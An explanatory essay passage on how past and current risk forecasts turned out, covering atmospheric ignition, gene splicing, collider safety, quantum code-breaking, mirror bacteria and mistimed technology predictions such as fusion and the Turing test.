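The first bomb split roughly one kilogram. The physicists also thought at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air this way, so the bomb was too weak by a factor of about a hundred million.

They still ended cautiously, writing that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. They were thinking of hydrogen bombs, which would be far more powerful than fission bombs. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, though the physicists who used it did not learn what the data were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation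 of nuclear-detonation waves*, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway fusion reaction "under any circumstances". The oceans would need about twenty times more deuterium than they have, and even then only a bomb hundreds of thousands of times stronger than any ever exploded could ignite them.

Calculation refuted Teller's worry, and measurements later confirmed the result. The physicists' handling of it is easier to criticise, since they tested the bomb in 1945 before anyone had made those measurements. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project checked the work, and Ord points out that those who did check it badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the strongest case against going ahead.

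A 1959 interview with Compton was taken to mean that he had approved the test because the odds of disaster were low enough. Horgan puts the odds at slightly less than one in three million, while other accounts put them at three in a million. LA-602 compares energies and does not estimate odds. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that there had been "no chance whatever".

### Spliced genes

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy.

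They thought, plausibly, that a laboratory worker might swallow some modified bacteria, which would then settle in the gut, multiply and pass to other people. For an epidemic, each carrier would have to infect more than one other person on average, which is the same condition as k above 1 in a chain reaction. Nobody knew whether a laboratory strain could do this, or whether a tumour virus's genes would do any harm inside a bacterium.

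In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included filters, sealed cabinets, and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as those with genes for very powerful toxins. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

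It began relaxing the rules in 1979 because of several kinds of evidence. Most of the experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* grown in laboratories since 1922. When people swallowed it, it usually disappeared from the gut within days. Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because it lacks many traits needed to cause an epidemic. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that a cell has to cut out before it can use the gene, which bacteria cannot do.

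The NIH also sponsored a direct test. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice, although a tiny dose of the virus itself does.

Relaxing the rules in stages tested the warning further, because any danger the precautions were containing should have appeared as they were lifted. By the early 1980s the rules exempted most routine work with K-12. Laboratories have since done far more of it, with no known epidemic, so the warning about ordinary gene splicing was a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole scare was a mistake, but nearly all the evidence for that view came after he signed.

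The evidence does not cover the most dangerous experiments, such as making a germ resistant to the drug that doctors use against it. These experiments still need special approval in the United States. Nobody has removed that precaution, so the absence of a disaster cannot show whether the precaution was necessary.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, in 2008. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe three ways in which people feared such machines could end the world:

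- Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light.
- A collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter. If this matter is more stable than the ordinary kind, a strangelet with a negative charge could pull in nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth.
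- A collision might create a tiny black hole that grew instead of evaporating.

The usual answer is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Each proton in the LHC was to carry 7 million million electronvolts (7 × 10¹² eV), which makes 14 × 10¹² for a head-on collision. A cosmic ray hits a proton that is standing still, which wastes most of its energy, so it needs far more to do the same:

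(14 × 10¹²)² / (2 × 0.94 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁷ eV

(The number 0.94 × 10⁹ is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Rays with at least this much energy have hit the Earth more than 10²² times. The LHC was designed to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions over its working life.

The comparison is incomplete because whatever a cosmic ray creates flies onwards at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave something slow enough to stay. Physicists addressed this by looking at other objects. For strangelets, a 1999 study considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. The study used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to estimate that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each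 year that RHIC ran.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes would not be a danger, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or grow fast enough that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers observe that such stars survive to a great age.

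In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that RHIC's experts had missed in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, the few observers left would look back on a long, safe history, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were destroyed often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They therefore put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

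### When the safety argument is wrong

Mangano went much further in a talk at Oxford where, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the actual chance of disaster, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far larger.

Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

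P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety study gives only P(X|A). Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The answer is one in a million, a thousand times the study's own figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so replacing the study's figure with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would still give one in a million.

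A reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation has about 30 steps, and if each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about three in a thousand.

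A hydrogen-bomb test gives the best illustration of such a flaw. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected about 5 megatons, the equivalent of 5 million tons of TNT, and thought it might be anywhere from 4 to 8. They got 15. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had counted on that. They had assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but a fast neutron breaks it up too:

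lithium-7 + neutron → tritium + helium-4 + neutron

The bomb had far more usable fuel than its designers thought. Their model wrongly implied that a yield of 15 megatons was practically impossible. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Ord thinks Bravo should also lower confidence in the wartime calculation about the atmosphere, since Bravo's designers had more time and knew more about fusion. Clever people checking their own work can miss something large, as he says, but the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield and left out a reaction they believed did not matter. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit, so they deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more easily than it does. An error by a factor of three would have eliminated their margin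 of 1.6, but it would hardly have mattered for a bomb that was a hundred million times too weak.

One objection to the formula is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. It could, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no activity could ever be judged safe enough. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments help because they would all have to fail together, which is why they praise the three-part case on black holes. They add that when an act has no plausible way of ending the world, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it looks just as risky, so the two risks cancel.

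They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that this method is mistaken and the study's estimate of one in a billion is right, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the study's figure.

P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is harder to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that allows a total risk of about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and said that the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment of its safety.

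They were right to ask for that argument, but it is easier to make than they suggest. A mistake in a safety study does not make strangelets stable or stop black holes from evaporating. Each disaster would require several speculative ideas about physics to all be true, whether or not the study is sound. RHIC had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. After they repaired the argument, their limit on the risk was about two thousand times lower than the earlier limit for strangelets. One case cannot establish the value of P(X|not A), but it shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

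### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Wells put atomic aircraft in his novel of 1914, and in 1946 the US Army Air Forces began trying to build one. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, and burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases about 4.3 × 10⁷, so the uranium can replace

8 × 10¹³ / 4.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 1,900,000 kg

of jet fuel. A bomber with a reactor could stay in the air for days without refuelling. The reactor would heat the air passing through a jet engine, as burning fuel normally does. General Electric showed in 1956 that this worked, by running a jet engine on reactor heat on the ground in Idaho. A converted B-36 bomber also carried a working reactor on 47 flights, though ordinary engines drove the aircraft.

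The main difficulty was protecting the crew. About 4.4 centimetres of lead stops nine-tenths of the energetic gamma rays from a reactor, so cutting them by a factor of a million takes six such layers, or about 26 centimetres. Wrapped around a reactor three metres across, that much lead weighs nearly 100 tons, more than half the weight of a loaded B-36. Lead does little to stop neutrons, which need a separate shield. Designers could save weight by moving part of the shielding from the reactor to the cockpit, but then ground crews could not safely go near the aircraft. A crash might also scatter the reactor's contents over the countryside.

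Engineers might have solved these problems with more time and money, but the reasons for doing so were disappearing. By the late 1950s tanker aircraft could refuel ordinary bombers in flight, and long-range missiles could reach the same targets in half an hour. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. He told Congress that it had taken 15 years and about $1 billion, and that the chance of a "militarily useful aircraft" in the foreseeable future was still very remote.

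Supporters of the nuclear-powered aircraft were right about the energy in uranium and that a reactor could run a jet engine. Their claim that a complete nuclear-powered aircraft was possible is very plausible but unproven, because no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. They wrongly expected the air force to still want it by the time it was ready.

### Why "it never happened" proves little

| Case | Why it never happened |
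|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Refuted by calculation, which measurements later supported |
| An epidemic from ordinary gene splicing | Tested and not found |
| Harm from the most dangerous gene-splicing experiments | Possibly averted by precaution |
| Destruction of the Earth by a collider | Tested by cosmic rays, and not found |
| The nuclear-powered aircraft | Feasible, as far as anyone could tell, but not wanted |

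Knowing only that none of these things happened is not enough to tell the rows of the table apart. We know the warnings about the atmosphere and ordinary gene splicing were wrong because physicists and biologists showed, through years of calculation and experiment, that the mechanism did not work. The absence of a disaster over those years would have been much weaker evidence on its own.

A warning can also be conditional on a technology being built. Anyone who said in 1950 that a fleet of nuclear-powered bombers would eventually contaminate a town was probably right, but nobody built the fleet, so no town was contaminated.

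Many warnings are about probabilities. In 1939 Rabi told Fermi that a ten per cent chance of something deadly was worth worrying about, but a danger with that probability usually does not happen. If a danger has a one per cent chance of happening, people who take precautions against it will look foolish 99 times in 100, even though their estimate was correct.

The LHC has run, with long breaks, for well over a decade. This is good evidence against a high risk, since a machine with a one-in-three chance of destroying the Earth each year would have only about a 2% chance of getting through ten years. (Tegmark and Bostrom's caution applies even here, because nobody would be left to record the other outcome.) But it is almost no help in deciding whether the yearly risk is one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰, because ten years without a disaster would be expected at either figure. To decide between them,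 physicists have to rely on the evidence from white dwarfs and on the quality of their own arguments.

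## Two forecasts still open: quantum code-breaking and mirror bacteria

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most private traffic on the internet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might spread through the living world with little to stop them. Nobody has built such a computer or a mirror bacterium, but governments have begun to act on both forecasts.

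### What Shor proved

Much of today's encryption relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a website's computer picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) compares the product to a padlock on public view. In RSA-2048, a widely used version, the product has up to 617 digits, and nobody knows how to find its factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

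Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number, say 7, and write down the remainders that its powers leave on division by 15:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (With larger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with the target, which is easy to extract. An unlucky starting number means trying again.)

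For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer's qubits can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a few thousand of them can represent an enormous number of powers together. Measuring them gives only one result, which would be useless by itself. Shor found a way to make the possibilities interfere, as waves do, so that results unrelated to the length of the pattern mostly cancel out.

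Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, put the main cost of factoring an n-bit number at about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, which are operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. For RSA-2048 that comes to

0.3 × 2048³ ≈ 2.6 billion

Doubling a key's length multiplies the work of breaking it by only eight, so longer keys give little protection. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys and secures Bitcoin and many other systems.

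Other kinds of encryption are much safer. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an attack on the common cipher AES-128 would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. At a million steps a second, that is about 585,000 years.

In 1994 the argument still had a serious gap, because qubits are so fragile that physicists doubted whether a long calculation could survive. Theorists closed the gap in 1995 and 1996 by proving that a machine can correct its own errors if they are rare enough to begin with, as Cain, Xu and colleagues recount in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). The missing piece was mathematical, whereas Szilard had lacked a fact about nature. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attack on RSA-2048 in a language that lets a computer check each step of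 a proof.

The theorem does not show that anyone can build the machine. It also does not rule out a fast way to factor numbers on ordinary computers, which would be a greater threat to encryption.

### How large a machine

A code-breaking quantum computer would have to be big because error correction spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds of unreliable physical ones. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours.

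Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, noisy qubits, reduced this by a factor of 20. He used a way of calculating with approximate remainders, so that the machine never has to hold a 2048-bit number in full, and he packed idle qubits more densely:

1,280 idle logical qubits × 430 = 550,400

131 active logical qubits × 1,352 = 177,112

workspace = 170,352

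total = 897,864 physical qubits

He rounded this up to a million. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs, so he allowed a week. He assumed the same hardware as in 2019, including one error per thousand operations, so all of the reduction came from better methods. Estimates of the critical mass similarly fell from tons to pounds before anyone had any pure uranium-235.

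Gidney saw no way to get another tenfold reduction without assuming different hardware, and the lower 2026 estimates for RSA do assume it. Cain and colleagues use atoms that are held by lasers and can be moved during the calculation. In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, used a type of superconducting qubit that resists one of the two main kinds of error. Many of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company that makes such qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, kept to conventional hardware but attacked elliptic curves instead of RSA.

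| Year | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Movable atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

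The last row assumes that each cat qubit goes about 100 years between errors of the kind it resists, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues warn that a small machine with very demanding parts may be harder to build than a large one with easier parts, so the falling numbers in the table overstate how much closer the attack has come.

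Today's machines are much smaller. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Live Science) gives 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 105 for Google's Willow. IBM has a 120-qubit processor, has announced one with 520, and plans to link two of those in 2027 (IBM 2026). Atomic machines have calculated with up to about 500 qubits. Physicists have also trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have not calculated with them.

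Counting physical qubits understates the remaining work. According to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*, IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations. Gidney's attack needs about 1,400 logical qubits and roughly 700 million Toffoli gates in each run. IBM does not define a hard operation precisely, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attack needs about 20 times as many logical qubits and more than a million times as many operations.

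Google's team withheld the details of its attack and published a cryptographic proof that it had the circuits, which lets others check the claim without learning how to carry out the attack. By June 2026, about three months later, other researchers had openly published a construction that needs comparable computing resources. Szilard's campaign for secrecy in 1939 failed in much the same way, because other physicists published their results.

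### Mosca's rule

Even if the machine is decades away, somebody can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once it exists. Michele Mosca, a cryptography researcher in Canada, expressed the resulting problem as a rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to safer encryption, and z the years until the machine exists. There is trouble if

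x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, the hospital will finish switching in 2035, nine years from now, and the machine arrives in 15 years. The secrecy period and the switch add up to 34 years, 19 more than the time until the machine arrives. A record sent in 2035 has to stay secret until 2060, but anyone who copied it can read it from 2041. Switching tomorrow would protect new records but not those already copied. If the records only had to stay secret for five years, the sum would be 14 years, and the need for secrecy would end a year before the machine arrived.

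Nobody knows z, but the rule still shows which organisations would be in trouble even on an optimistic guess. The rule applies less to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. For most purposes, a signature forged in 2041 does no harm if everyone stopped trusting that kind of signature in 2035.

### Standards and deadlines

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST adopted its first three standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. They rely on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve, but no one has proved that these problems are hard. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that in 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. The proposed remedy therefore has weaker mathematical support than the danger. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend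 using old and new methods together during the transition, so that an attacker would have to break both.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, an executive order of 22 June 2026 requires US agencies to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and to change those systems' digital signatures by the end of 2031. Mosca's rule suggests a good reason for this sequence. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that the remaining systems have until 2035, the earlier target for the whole migration. The European Union also wants critical infrastructure to switch by 2030. Dille (2026) reports in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* that NIST published a roadmap in October to help organisations plan the change.

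Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late." She may well be right about information that must stay secret for decades, though almost any deadline would be too late for that. For signatures, 2031 looks fairly safe given the present machines. In 2025 Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported similar dates because, he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

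### Mirror-image molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each molecule. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot get energy from it, because their enzymes do not fit it.

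A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Chemistry works practically the same way in both forms, so there is no known reason such a cell could not live. Ordinary bacteria show that a cell of this general design can survive outdoors, which Drexler could not show for his replicators. But making a mirror bacterium would require major advances. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

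In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria could cause exceptional harm. They inferred this from the shapes of the bacteria's molecules. Immune systems recognise many germs by their molecular shapes, and might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on molecular fit, so they might not attack mirror bacteria.

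The number of ordinary bacteria stays roughly level in the long run because about as many die as are born, so their multiplication factor k stays near 1. If a mirror bacterium escaped most of what kills ordinary bacteria, its k could stay above 1 for much longer. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the 300-page technical study published with the paper considered fatal infections in people and the extinction of vulnerable plants and animals.

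The scientists concluded that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created" unless strong evidence showed that they would not be especially dangerous. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that the recommendation included organisms with built-in safety features, and that the group asked funders not to pay for such work. The group did not object to research on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Several of the scientists had themselves hoped to create mirror organisms one day.

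### Objections

A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, which might keep k below 1 in many places. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a germ that grows slowly can still spread if hardly anything kills it.

British government advisers also objected, according to the news site KZ24, that the reversed shapes that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could stop it from infecting cells in some of the usual ways. This weakens the comparison with ordinary germs, many of which are closely adapted to their hosts. The worry remains, though, because bacteria that are harmless to healthy people can kill patients whose immune systems have failed, often without any special adaptation.

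The hardest problem is that nobody has observed a mirror organism. Each step of the argument is plausible, but the warning is right only if the organism can do all of these things: feed, survive, infect and spread. Its weaknesses may also offset some of its strengths. Tests on live bacteria largely settled the gene-splicing worries behind Asilomar, but testing mirror bacteria that way would require making them first.

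### What institutions decided

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that making mirror organisms failed their test for acceptable research. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson found this notable because both men have defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Imperiale and Casadevall argued that even the remotest possibility of an escape must count if it could threaten human existence. Taken literally, that argument would also have ruled out the particle colliders. Their better reason is that the benefits are small compared with the risks.

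In July 2026, the US government introduced a policy that, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, prohibits several kinds of dangerous biological research. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among them. A scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General warned the same year that creating such organisms could have catastrophic consequences.

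On 31 July the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* rejects the usual approach of watching a technology and dealing with harms as they appear, because once one mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to make it could spread quickly. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the plan calls for cooperation with China and treats secrecy as unworkable and destabilising.

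### A theorem and an inference

A quantum computer that meets Gidney's specifications would break RSA-2048. Nobody knows whether or when one will be built, but engineers can measure their progress in qubits and error rates. With mirror bacteria, the harm is also uncertain. Even with complete instructions for making one, biologists would not know whether it could survive in a field.

The responses also differ because of what people want from each technology. Companies are building quantum computers for chemistry and other uses, and hardly anyone proposes to stop them, so the sensible defence is to replace the vulnerable encryption. An organisation that does so protects its own new messages even if others do nothing. If nobody ever builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption, the organisation will have wasted some money.

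Mirror organisms have few known uses that mirror molecules could not serve, so little would be lost by not making them, and the ban is reasonable even if the evidence of danger is fairly weak. But the ban protects people only if every laboratory able to make mirror organisms obeys it, and if they all do, nobody will learn whether the warning was correct.

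## Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Mosca's rule depends on when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive, which nobody can reliably predict. People who correctly foresaw earlier technologies often could not reliably predict when they would arrive either.

| Who and when | Date claim | What happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Carbon dioxide doubles in perhaps 3,000 years | It could double late this century | About 2,800 years sooner |
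| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Nobody flies for fifty years | He and his brother flew in 1903 | 48 years sooner |
| Wells, 1914 | Atomic bombs fall on cities in 1956 | They fell in 1945 | 11 years sooner |
| Clarke, February 1945 | Relay satellites in perhaps half a century | Syncom 3 in 1964 | About 30 years sooner |
| Clarke, October 1945 | Atomic rockets within twenty years | None has flown | 61 years overdue |
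| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer often passes for human in about fifty years | 2014 or 2025, depending on the test | 14 or 25 years later |
| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy within two decades | A laboratory gain in 2022, but no power station | 47 years later, or still overdue |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years later |
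| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | Not yet | 41 years overdue |

These cases show that a predicted date can be decades too early or too late. Because they are famous, they are no guide to how often forecasters get the date wrong.

Some of the claims were also less firm than a table makes them look. Wells was writing a novel and did not stand by his dates. Wright was recalling his remark when he told a French audience in November 1908 that he had made it to his brother Orville seven years earlier and had avoided predictions ever since. A later biography gives his figure as a thousand years.

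*Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an online catalogue, dates Simon's chess forecast to 1958 and credits it to him and Allen Newell. Simon made it in a talk in November 1957, and the two men published it in January 1958. The catalogue also attributes to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, a 1970 prediction that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine that printed the prediction had misquoted him.

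Turing made an unusually exact prediction that, after five minutes of typed conversation, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from a person. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges. That just met his condition, but largely because the persona gave the judges a reason to excuse bad answers. In a stricter experiment in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk to both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a human character. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

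### What the forecasters could not know

Wells could not have worked out a date for the bomb, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. With a war to fight, physicists built the bomb less than seven years after that discovery.

Wright's missing fact was much smaller. In the summer of 1901 his glider produced only about a third of the lift he had calculated. Engineers of the time used the formula

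lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number for the wing's shape

with k set at 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The true value is about 0.0033, so this error alone made the brothers expect half as much lift again as they could get. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings and learned which shapes worked. Wright had given up on flight for his lifetime a few months before he found most of what he needed.

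Turing expected computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits by 2000, and ordinary home computers had roughly that much. He thought the main difficulty would be programming, and estimated that about sixty people could write the program in fifty years. He also suggested teaching a simple machine instead, which is closer to what worked, but it took far more storage than he allowed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up

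175,000,000,000 × 16 = 2.8 × 10¹²

or 2,800 times his figure. The supporting technology he predicted arrived on time and was much too small.

### Fusion

Bhabha, an Indian physicist, made his forecast as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades". The United States had already shown that fusion releases energy when it exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

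The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium and releases 17.6 MeV. The nuclei repel each other, so the gas has to be extremely hot, and it has to keep its heat long enough for many of them to fuse. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how density, temperature and the time the gas holds its heat trade off against each other. In its modern form, the condition for a gas that keeps itself hot is roughly

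density × temperature × time > 3 × 10²¹

with density in nuclei per cubic metre, temperature in thousands of electronvolts and time in seconds. Take a gas with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, at 15,000 electronvolts, or about 170 million degrees. It needs to hold its heat for

3 × 10²¹ / (10²⁰ × 15) = 2 seconds

The fusion machines of the 1950s held their gas in place for a few thousandths of a second at best. Physicists had hoped magnetic fields would confine the gas, but it was turbulent and leaked much faster than simple theory implied. They could learn this only by building machines. In January 1958 a British team announced that its machine, ZETA, had probably achieved fusion, and Cockcroft said he was 90% certain. Within months the team found that the neutrons it had detected came from another process.

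In December 2022 physicists in California fired 2.05 million joules of laser energy at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 million joules of fusion energy. This could be read as fulfilling Bhabha's prediction, 47 years late. But the lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid, so the equipment produced about 1% of the energy it used and could not have served as a power station.

The delay is often blamed on a lack of money, with some justification. In 1976 the US government published a plan with five possible budgets. Under the largest, the plan projected a demonstration power plant by 1990. Under the smallest, which roughly continued then-current spending, it projected that one would never be built. American spending later fell below even that level. But nobody can tell whether the largest budget would have produced a plant by 1990, because the government never spent that much, and Bhabha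 had attached no budget to his twenty-year forecast.

### A device with five missing parts

A small calculation shows how badly a well-informed forecaster can do. Suppose a device needs five parts that nobody yet has. Each takes ten years on average to arrive, independently of the others, and the chance of its arriving in the next year never changes, however long people have already waited. (Statisticians call such a waiting time exponential, and radium atoms decay in the same way.)

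With five parts outstanding, the first of them arrives after 10/5 = 2 years on average. Then four are left, and the next takes 10/4 years, and so on:

2 + 2.5 + 3.3 + 5 + 10 ≈ 23 years

Someone who reasons that each part is ten years away, and therefore that the device is too, has about a 10% chance of being right that it will exist by then:

(1 − 1/e)⁵ = 0.632⁵ ≈ 0.10

Even a forecaster who does the sum correctly still faces a wide range of dates, with a 5% chance that the device arrives within 8 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 46.

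If four of the parts already exist, the expected wait is 10 years, and it remains 10 years for as long as the last part is missing. So a forecaster who says "ten years" in 1955, and again in 1965 and 1975, may have reasoned correctly every time. For the same reason, it may be a little unfair to mock physicists for always saying that fusion is thirty years away.

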